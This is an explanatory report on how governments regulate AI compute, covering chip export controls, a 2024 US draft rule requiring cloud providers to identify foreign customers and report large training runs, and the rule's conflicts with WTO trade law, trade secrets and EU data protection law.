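# International coordination of AI compute regulation and its conflicts with trade law, confidentiality and privacy

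## What compute rules demand and which laws they meet

AI compute regulation is the set of laws and administrative rules that governments use to control or track the computing power, or "compute", behind artificial intelligence. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and companies use it to train and run AI models. The chips, the data centres, their owners and their customers are often in different countries, so one government's rule about any of them has effects in other countries, which have their own laws on trade, business secrets and privacy.

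The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed a year later, required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters; President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of compute. These measures are unilateral, meaning that one government or bloc adopted each of them without agreement from the others it affects. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, Heim, Fist and colleagues warned that unilateral measures could have unintended adverse consequences. They called for international coordination on the questions where AI regulation conflicts with trade law, confidentiality and privacy, and left the detailed legal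 analysis to others.

### Why governments regulate compute

Data, algorithms and finished AI models are files that can be easily copied and sent across a border in seconds. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute differs in four ways. It is detectable, because training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) takes thousands of chips in large buildings that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip. It is quantifiable, because anyone with the right records can count chips, hours and calculations. Its supply is concentrated, because very few companies can make the chips.

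Export controls are effective mainly because of that last property. Making an AI chip requires machines that print the finest circuits, a factory that uses them, high-bandwidth memory to feed the processor data, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify and enforce international AI agreements, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the leading printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory.

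Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Packaging scores 8,100, since one firm does about 90% of it, leading-edge printing machines score 10,000, and cloud platforms score 1,410. Akimitsu also explains why governments use export controls on upstream parts. Each part is such a small share of the final cost that a higher price hardly matters, but losing it stops production, and competition authorities can do little about a supplier in another country.

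The low score for cloud platforms could mislead, though, because the index counts firms, while a regulator cares about which jurisdiction those firms fall under. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies compete with one another, but all five answer to the US government. Two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies like these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government that wants to know what such developers are doing can therefore ask the companies that rent them the hardware.

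Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the cost of a given capability, and that some narrow models may be dangerous even though they use little compute.

### The four kinds of duty

Export licences, the oldest tool, require a company to apply to its government before sending a listed chip to a listed destination. The government can refuse or attach conditions. US rules sort chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Licences govern possession of the chip and give governments much less control over remote access, where a customer uses chips over a network.

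Regulating remote access involves compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power from data centres (also called cloud or infrastructure-as-a-service providers). A know-your-customer (KYC) duty, modelled on banking, obliges a provider to establish who a customer is, and who ultimately owns or controls it, before serving it. Providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of this. Catching a well-funded customer who wants to stay hidden would probably take something like the "enhanced due diligence" done by banks, which may commission an intelligence report on an owner. Such checks are expensive per customer, which is bearable if the duty covers only the few who rent at frontier scale, but much less so if it covers everybody.

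Governments can require reports on events, such as training runs, or on facilities. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and required owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast internal networking, to declare the clusters and their locations. More generally, the developer, the compute provider or both can report a training run, and if both do, officials can compare the reports. This comparison is less useful where developer and provider are the same company, as at Google, or close partners. Heim and colleagues point out that both then gain from false reporting. They also distinguish reporting from record keeping, in which a provider may store usage records for years and hand them over only on a legal order or a well-founded suspicion. Record keeping conflicts much less with privacy law and trade secrets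 than continuously sending data to a ministry.

Access is the most intrusive duty. Officials, or experts they appoint, may query a model, read its code or inspect a data centre. The EU AI Act contains powers of this sort over the largest models. Access lets officials check claims that a usage record cannot settle. A provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, but at present it cannot confirm which dataset went into training, or whether a particular safety test took place, without looking at the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide code and data from the machine's operator, may eventually narrow that gap because it can prove chosen facts about what ran.

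### How many chips make a reportable training run

Laws express training thresholds in operations, often abbreviated FLOP, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Dividing a threshold by the number of operations one chip can perform in the time available gives the number of chips needed to reach it. A chip's output depends on its peak speed and its utilisation, the share of peak speed it sustains in practice. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at 34% utilisation.

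Those assumptions give a smaller number. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. That speed assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros, and falls by half without it (NVIDIA, 2024). Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the relevant peak is about 990 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10^15.

- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.78 million seconds
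- 10^26 operations ÷ 7.78 million seconds = 1.29 × 10^19 operations per second
- 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.34 = 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip
- 1.29 × 10^19 ÷ 3.4 × 10^14 = about 38,000 chips

Sixty thousand H100s running this way would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The 60,000 figure would be right only if utilisation were about 22%. Using the slower version of the H100, which plugs into an ordinary server, raises the count only to about 47,000. The paper doesn't show its calculation, so the source of the difference is unclear, and 38,000 is the better number.

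A provider could calculate this from its billing records, which already show the chip type, number of chips and hours. The result is an upper limit on the size of any single job, because the customer may have run many small ones. It also depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 runs twice as fast, so about 19,000 chips would be enough, although the legal count would still be 10^26 operations. TPP corrects for this by multiplying speed by bit length, so 990 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800.

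The two American thresholds were also poorly matched. The 38,000 chips have a combined peak of 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second, well under the 10^20 at which a cluster became reportable, so a company could have trained a reportable model without having to report the cluster. A developer could also split a run across providers, leaving each with a share too small to report.

Thresholds also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 34% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations in a little over two days. The same page reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold each year. An Epoch AI list that runs to about mid-2025 includes 33 models above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and gives only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, an estimate above 10^26.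 A legislature that wants to cover only the few largest training runs has to keep raising its threshold, and two legislatures that raise theirs at different times will have different rules for the same model.

### How a rule made alone can backfire

A unilateral rule can go wrong in at least five ways. Customers and providers may move to a country with lighter rules, which is fairly easy when they can use a data centre remotely. The government may then lose track of risky work, since the projects with the most to hide have the most reason to leave. Buyers may turn to rival suppliers, or their governments may fund new ones, and each substitute weakens the original controls. Other governments may retaliate with their own restrictions, especially if they see the rule as protectionism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records pushback from countries worried about "AI protectionism"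 and American dominance. Finally, one country may order a company to disclose a record that another country forbids it to disclose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several drawbacks of international coordination, including lost sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiment and long negotiations among countries with different priorities. Whether a joint rule is better than a national one therefore depends on how easily the regulated activity can move to another country. Chip factories take years to build, while a cloud customer can change provider far faster, so the case for coordination looks stronger for customer identification and reporting than for controls on chipmaking equipment.

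### The trade rules

Most governments that regulate compute have also promised one another not to obstruct trade, mainly through the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report by the WTO secretariat, simulates how AI could affect trade. In the simulations, universal AI adoption with strong productivity growth adds almost 14 percentage points to world trade growth by 2040, and uneven adoption with weak productivity growth adds about half that.

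Two principles recur throughout the agreements. Most-favoured-nation treatment forbids a member from treating one member's goods or services worse than another's. National treatment forbids it from treating foreign goods or services worse than domestic ones.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers trade in goods, including chips. Its Article XI bans restrictions on imports and exports other than duties, taxes and charges, expressly including those imposed through export licences. A licensing system that blocks chip shipments therefore needs an exception to be lawful. If it allows shipments to allies but refuses them to rivals, it is also hard to reconcile with the most-favoured-nation duty, which in the GATT extends to export rules. National treatment has little to do with exports, because it protects imported goods once they are inside the market.

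Governments invoke the security exception for chip controls. It allows a WTO member to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, in listed circumstances that include supplying a military establishment and an "emergency in international relations". A parallel provision covers services. How far WTO judges may second-guess a government that relies on the security exception is contested, and the question bears directly on China's complaint against US chip controls.

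Renting out chips is a service, and falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* sets out its four modes of supply, all of which have some application to cloud computing:

- Mode 1, cross-border supply: a company in Singapore rents chips in a Virginia data centre without leaving its office. Most remote access looks like this.
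- Mode 2, consumption abroad: a Brazilian company sends its engineers to Texas, where they rent and use a cluster on the spot.
- Mode 3, commercial presence: an American provider sets up a subsidiary in Frankfurt and serves German customers from a data centre there.
- Mode 4, presence of natural persons: a provider sends a technician to Jakarta for a month to install a customer's system. This matters least for compute rules.

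Most-favoured-nation treatment applies to all services except where members listed exemptions. National treatment and market access (freedom from quotas and similar limits) apply only where a member's schedule promises them for a given sector and mode of supply. Whether a customer-identification rule breaches national treatment can therefore depend on what a government wrote in the 1990s under a heading such as data processing. Members must also administer their rules on services in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner", and licensing requirements should be no more burdensome than necessary.

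These duties protect foreign services and their suppliers, so a foreign provider that a rule shuts out has a much clearer claim than a foreign customer whom an American provider turns away. A compute threshold can also discriminate without mentioning nationality. If every company above 10^26 operations is foreign, a rule that starts at 10^26 burdens only foreigners, and its drafters should expect to have to explain why they chose that number.

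The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) is narrower. It covers mandatory requirements for the characteristics of goods or how they are made, voluntary standards, and the procedures for testing whether goods conform. The mandatory requirements must not restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as national security. A law requiring every AI chip on the market to contain a location sensor would probably fall under the TBT Agreement, but a law requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would not, because it regulates a service.

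### Trade secrets, confidentiality and personal data

Compute rules also conflict with laws that protect information, and these laws protect different parties. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect such information. Customer confidentiality arises from a relationship, usually a contract, in which the provider promises not to disclose what it knows about the customer, whether or not that information is valuable. The customer can release the provider from this promise. Cloud contracts normally allow disclosure when the law compels it, but this leaves open which country's law applies. Personal data is information about an identifiable living person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person rights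 over the data, which an employer cannot waive in a contract with a cloud company.

One line in a report can contain personal data, confidential information and a trade secret. Suppose a provider tells a ministry that a robotics company, whose account is in the name of Ana Prado, has booked 38,000 H100s for 90 days from 1 March. Prado's name is personal data, and the whole entry is confidential between the provider and its customer. The size and date of the booking may also be the company's trade secret, because a competitor could use them to work out how large the company's next model will be and roughly when it will appear.

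Heim and colleagues sort the information that providers hold, or could collect, into five groups. The last column of the table shows how the distinctions above apply to each group.

| Information | Examples | Protection mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, billing addresses, internet addresses | Personal data, confidentiality |
| Billing records | Type of chip, number, hours of use | Confidentiality, sometimes trade secrets |
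| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Confidentiality, sometimes trade secrets |
| Readings from single machines | Processor and memory use | Confidentiality, trade secrets where they hint at a model's design |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, settings | Trade secrets, and personal data if the training data contains any |

KYC requires the data in the first row. A report on a training run requires the first two rows and perhaps the third, while official access to a model can extend to the last, which covers data that providers do not normally see. Heim and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the GDPR protects natural persons and places fewer limits on information about companies, since only a small number of companies train frontier models. That seems right for chip counts and hours, but it is less reassuring for customer identification, because the owners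 a provider has to trace are ultimately natural persons.

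## The US proposal to make cloud providers identify and report foreign AI developers

Between 2021 and 2024, the US government drafted a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and tell the government when one of those customers trained a very large AI model. The rule never took effect, but the Department of Commerce published its full text, including deadlines and lists of required information, so the draft shows in detail what providers would have to do under such a rule.

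### From hacking to AI training

The proposal started as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) connects the order to the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. The work then stalled, partly because the industry objected.

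US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them, and a bill in Congress would have banned renting too. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023, Egan and Heim (2023) opposed a ban and proposed identity checks instead. They argued that a government cannot recall a chip after export, whereas a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time and already knows how much each customer uses. They wanted full checks only for customers above a compute threshold, set at first around the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. For these customers, a provider would identify the company, its directors and its owners, ask what the compute was for, and report any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government.

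Executive Order 14110, issued at the end of the same month, required the Department of Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in hacking, and to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers. Commerce combined the requirements of both orders in one draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January.

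The draft required identity checks on every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server, which made it much broader than the scheme Egan and Heim proposed. But it was narrower in leaving out American developers, who were supposed to report their own large training runs directly to the government.

### What a provider would have had to do

The duty applied to any US person offering cloud infrastructure, including US resellers. Commerce estimated that this covered between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure counts every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell computing. A foreign subsidiary of a US provider did not count as a US provider, so a customer might have avoided the rule by signing with one, although a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might still have been covered as a foreign reseller.

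Each provider would run a customer identification program. It would collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from everyone who applied for an account, then determine which applicants were foreign and verify their identities. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercised substantial control over it or held at least 25% of it. A provider that could not verify someone's identity might refuse the account or monitor it more closely while it kept trying. Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it.

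The proposal required a provider to file a report on AI training when it had "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that resulted or could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the requirement by choosing not to investigate. One of the Department of Commerce's examples is a US company that invests in a foreign start-up partly with cloud credits and has reason to believe that the start-up will use them to train such a model. In another, a training job that does not meet the technical conditions at first becomes reportable when the training changes partway through.

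The draft gave no compute threshold. The Commerce Department planned to publish the technical conditions later in separate rules, which it could update as technology changed. The executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

From the transaction, or from learning of it, the provider had 15 calendar days to report. The report covered two subjects:

- The customer: name, ultimate owner, address, the place the training request came from, payment details down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet, and the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.
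- The training run: estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, the main type of AI chip, how the customer protected the finished model from theft, and any security breach in the past four years that had exposed a model or its source code.

Commerce could ask follow-up questions, which the provider had to answer within another 15 days.

Foreign resellers, which rent American servers and let them out again, were harder to reach because they are not US persons, so the draft regulated them through their US providers. A provider could deal only with resellers that ran an equivalent identification program, and would have to give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request. The reseller would report a training run to the provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller failed to report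 and did not correct the failure, the provider would have to suspend service. In effect, the provider would enforce American rules on a foreign business and could itself be penalized for violations. The civil fine was $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison.

The proposal would also let Commerce impose "special measures" that prohibit or restrict accounts for a foreign person, or for people across a foreign jurisdiction, if it linked that person or jurisdiction to malicious cyber activity.

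### What became of the rule

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the reports on AI training lost their legal basis. The identity checks could still have gone ahead because they rested on a separate order that Trump had issued in 2021. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted. The department does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026.

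In November 2026, Commerce again moved to regulate remote access, this time through export licences. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

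### What a provider can tell without reading the customer's data

A provider could have filled in much of the report proposed in 2024 from its own order records, including the chip type, the dates and a rough count of operations. It would have had to ask the customer about past breaches and how the model was protected, with little ability to check the answers.

The provider also has to recognise that a job is a training run. Heim and colleagues describe signs of frontier training that are visible from outside. It uses tens of thousands of chips, keeps them busy at a fairly constant level, moves data between machines in characteristic patterns, and exchanges little data with the internet. Serving a finished model to the public should look different, because requests arrive from users all day. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that companies often already collect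 such measurements to improve their service.

Software can do some of this sorting. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on hardware readings from more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished between AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower in real data centres, because researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even at 95%, a provider that sorted 1,000 large jobs would get about 50 wrong, and some of those mistakes would report innocent customers to the government. A customer could also try to disguise a training run by altering its pattern of hardware use, although this would probably slow the training down.

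Measuring the amount of compute is easier, because billing records give a rough total, which the provider can refine with data from chip counters, memory traffic or power draw. But this total is only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, and may be well above the actual amount. Egan and Heim note that developing a model, including experiments, may use two to four times as much compute as the training itself. A customer billed for 10^26 operations might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

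None of these readings shows whether a model can help with hacking, which was the stated reason for the rule. Finding that out or checking the training data would require access to the customer's content, and some providers now sell confidential computing services designed to make such access technically impossible.

### A training run split across three countries

Suppose a French developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and buys a third of the compute from each of three providers, in the United States, Japan and Canada. If each country applies a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations only to its own providers' records, none of the three governments receives a report, because each provider supplies 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold.

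The developer could use the three providers one after another for 30 days each, moving the partly trained model between them, or use all three at once for 90 days. The table assumes H100 chips at 34% utilisation, as in the earlier calculation. There, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days took about 38,000 chips, together performing 1.29 × 10^19 operations per second.

| What each provider sees | One after another, 30 days each | All at once, 90 days |
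|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Chips rented | About 57,000 | About 19,000 |
| Operations per second | 1.93 × 10^19 | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| Compared with the rate that reaches 10^26 in 90 days | 150% | 50% |
| Data entering or leaving | A large transfer at each handover | Constant exchange with the other two sites |

If the developer uses the providers in turn, the American provider sees a customer who computes fast enough to pass 10^26 operations in 60 days but leaves after 30. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total so that they can notice this pattern. A high rate is only grounds for asking questions, since the customer may really have had a month's work to do. The developer could also stay below any chosen rate by training more slowly, which would delay the release.

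Using all three providers at once also hides the rate, but it is technically awkward because the sites have to keep exchanging model updates over long distances. Developers prefer one tightly connected cluster. Many providers also meter the data entering and leaving their clusters, so a steady flow between three of them would be a clue.

Connecting the rentals requires five facts from each provider: the customer's verified owner, the total operations, the start and end dates, the rate, and the timing and volume of large data transfers. Ownership matters most, because the developer could open the accounts through three shell companies that look unrelated. Once the accounts are traced to the same owner, their totals add up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Training three separate models with 5 × 10^25 operations each would give the same sum. But if the rentals follow one another and a large file leaves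 Japan just before one arrives in Canada, a single run is much more likely, and a regulator would have good reason to question the developer.

The sharing also has to begin well below the legal threshold. Egan and Heim suggest internal warnings at 50% and 80%, but each provider in this example would reach the first warning just as it finished its part of the work. If a developer split 10^26 operations evenly among ten providers, each would perform 10^25, which takes only about 3,800 H100s running for 90 days. To catch work split among more providers, a scheme has to circulate more records about customers who are doing nothing reportable.

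Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing such records, though they see an encouraging precedent in an earlier statement by US competition authorities that accepted the sharing of information on cyber threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Governments could combine the records themselves, but in this example three governments each hold one part. The 2024 draft would have given the US government at most the American third, unless the Japanese or Canadian provider was reselling American capacity.

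### The case against acting alone

Egan and Heim supported a US scheme but expected it to lose influence if other countries did not join, because customers who value privacy would move to countries with lighter rules. The US government would then also learn less about foreign AI development, since it relies on foreign developers renting computing power from American companies.

In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF argued that law-abiding foreign customers might choose a non-American cloud, while criminals would stay and lie, using stolen cards, shell companies or accounts bought from verified customers. It also expected the proposal to conflict with European data protection law. On the AI reports, ITIF objected that foreign companies do not want the US government to know how they use the cloud, that the information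 could include trade secrets, and that malicious developers could stay just under any reporting threshold.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, argued that a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everybody, so a rule about foreigners would also cover Americans. Commerce had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, but the coalition cited a survey of banks in which a single customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. It also quoted a presidential advisory committee, which had concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might increase friction with allies. The committee was judging a version that collected national identification information, and Commerce later dropped the requirement for national identification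 numbers.

Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". They add that other governments may be wary of letting Washington order a cloud company to cut off a customer if they don't know how Washington makes such decisions. A unilateral rule could also help those in Europe who want to favour local cloud companies over American ones.

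Supporters answered the complaint about cost by saying that the rules would affect few companies. Allison and Triolo note that US officials could describe the rules as narrowly targeted, applying at first to only "a handful of foreign companies" able to train the most advanced models. Egan and Heim make the same point about their own scheme. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and even a $4,500 review would be less than 0.01% of that. Orders of this size usually go through a sales team, so the provider is already talking to the customer.

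This is a good defence of the training reports and of the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, but not of the rest of the 2024 draft, which required checks on every foreign account and covered services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of these broader checks and leave the checks out of their analysis. Rules that affect only a few companies can also still cause diplomatic problems. Allison and Triolo suggest that the French objections may partly reflect the influence of one company, the AI developer Mistral.

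### Evidence that customers would move

The evidence for relocation is weak. Both filings contain forecasts, and the coalition's members would have borne the costs of the rule. Some commenters in the 2021 consultation had already predicted lost business. Because the rule never took effect, nobody could observe how customers would respond to it, and there is no known documented case of a developer leaving a US provider over the proposal.

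There is some indirect evidence that customers would leave American providers. ITIF points to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law on access to data that American companies hold overseas, which France and other EU countries have used to justify rules that disadvantage American providers. Because this was a reaction by governments, it is better evidence that governments would retaliate than that customers would leave. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Customers can clearly obtain compute across borders, but a company facing a ban has far more reason to do so than one that has to file a form.

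Evasion may be the more immediate problem, judging by the experience of banking. US banks had to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but according to Egan and Heim, few complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers began to split their transactions to stay below the reporting threshold.

A frontier developer would also have had few alternatives to American cloud providers. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure, by Allison and Triolo's figures, and American companies still own most of the world's AI compute. Someone who needs 38,000 advanced chips for three months cannot easily find them elsewhere, whereas a small business can easily rent ordinary servers from another provider. The 2024 draft would have put such businesses through identity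 checks for very little gain in oversight of AI. The customers most likely to leave were therefore probably those who mattered least for AI safety, at least until other countries build more large data centres.

### Reporting to the customer's own government

Allison and Triolo propose an arrangement that would avoid sending foreign companies' secrets directly to the US government. Each AI developer would report large training runs to its own government. Participating governments would then exchange selected information under criteria they had agreed on in advance. American cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had notified its government, instead of routinely reporting the details of foreign training runs to the United States.

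In the example, the French developer would report the whole run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations to the French government. The duty applies to the developer's total, so splitting the work among providers would not remove it. The French government might tell the US, Japanese and Canadian governments that a run above the threshold was under way and when it would end, without sharing the details of the developer's security.

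This answers much of the sovereignty objection and reduces the trade secrets objection, but it does less to address dishonesty. A developer who wanted to hide the run would not notify the French government, and each provider, seeing only 5 × 10^25 operations, would have no reason to ask for proof of notification. To catch this, providers would still have to give their own governments a few facts about customers well below the threshold, and the governments would have to compare them. Providers could share much less than in the 2024 report. The verified owner, operations, dates, rate and transfers would be enough, without card numbers or a history of breaches.

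The arrangement also depends on each government's willingness to question its own leading AI company, which may be difficult if the company has political influence. Egan and Heim suggest an intergovernmental body, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force for money laundering, to align standards and share information about risks.

Developers from countries outside the agreement would have no participating government to report to. Allison and Triolo leave open how to treat these developers, and regard China as the main difficulty. They think China would be more likely to accept identity checks as part of a multilateral agreement than as a US demand, but expect that getting it to accept them would be a significant challenge even then.

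## European data protection law against foreign demands for cloud records

The US reporting proposal of 2024 relied on American providers being able to hand over what they knew about foreign customers. If the records are in Europe, EU law may forbid this, and the provider would then have to break one government's law or the other's unless a treaty or an exception applies. The same conflict arose over police demands for emails long before anyone proposed reports on AI training, and Congress wrote the main American law on the subject to deal with those demands.

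### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over account information stored in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on access to customer data, did not authorise warrants for data in other countries. A district court disagreed, but an appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress changed the law a month later, the government obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

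The US *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires a provider to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. This covers the contents of communications and any other record about a customer, which would include billing records and chip counts. The US Department of Justice maintains in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* that the Act only clarified existing law, although a US appeals court had ruled that the earlier law did not reach data stored abroad.

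The CLOUD Act extended the reach of existing legal demands without creating a new kind. Investigators can get a customer's name, address, session times and payment details with a subpoena. For other records, such as chip usage, they generally need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. They need a warrant for contents. The Act therefore gives the government no power to demand a report on every large training run. The 2024 proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead.

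The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days after receiving a demand to ask a court to cancel or narrow it. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. The court weighs factors such as the penalties the provider could face abroad and the importance of the information to the investigation.

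This procedure covers only demands for the contents of communications, so a provider could not use it to resist an order for records of chip-hours. The provider would have to invoke comity, an older principle under which American courts consider the interests of foreign states. The CLOUD Act leaves comity in place, but courts often order disclosure even after considering those interests. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence to foreign proceedings did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it.

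Under an executive agreement, each country removes the legal barriers that would stop providers from obeying the other's orders. The US Department of Justice describes this as an alternative to mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) explains that the foreign government can go directly to an American provider without US officials reviewing each request. The US Attorney General must certify that the country protects privacy and civil liberties. The foreign government's orders must concern serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be open to review by a court or other independent authority, and they may not target Americans.

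The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. France and the EU appear to have none, and the Cross-Border Data Forum reports some doubt that the EU as a whole could sign one under the Act, although a member state could. An agreement on these terms would not let France collect routine reports on American training runs, because training a model is not a crime. France would have little reason to grant the United States more than it received.

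### The two tests in the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company that sends personal data out of the EU needs a legal basis under Article 6 for disclosing it and a ground under Chapter V for sending it abroad. Article 48 allows a foreign judgment or administrative decision demanding personal data to be enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

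The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, interprets this provision in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). The guidelines apply it to any official request, including those from financial regulators and national security agencies, so a demand from the US Department of Commerce would count. Without a treaty, a foreign order has no legal force in the EU, but a company may still comply if it can pass both tests on other grounds.

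The GDPR's legal grounds for disclosing data in response to a foreign demand are narrow. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member state law, which can include a treaty. Consent is usually unsuitable when a state is using its authority to demand the data. A company can rely on its own "legitimate interests" only in exceptional circumstances, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that it cannot do so to collect and store data for law enforcement when this is unrelated to its business. Chapter V of the GDPR allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest or for legal claims, but the EDPB thinks these exceptions are mainly for occasional transfers, so they are poorly suited to regular reporting.

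The GDPR's limit on stockpiling personal data is a problem for know-your-customer rules. A cloud provider needs to know whom to invoice but may have little commercial reason to find out who owns 25% of the customer. If it collects the owners' names in Europe only because an American rule requires them, it may be breaking the GDPR before it reports anything.

The rules also depend on which company receives the order. Article 48 applies if the US government sends its demand to a company in the EU. The EDPB considers it inapplicable if the demand goes to an American parent company, which then asks its European subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary must still pass both tests, but the second is easier to pass if the parent belongs to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. American officials therefore have good reason to send their demands to the parent.

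### The third transatlantic framework

The Data Privacy Framework rests on an "adequacy decision", a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two earlier adequacy decisions for the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, both in cases brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found both times that US surveillance fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. In the Privacy Shield ruling, the court objected that surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson who handled Europeans' complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies.

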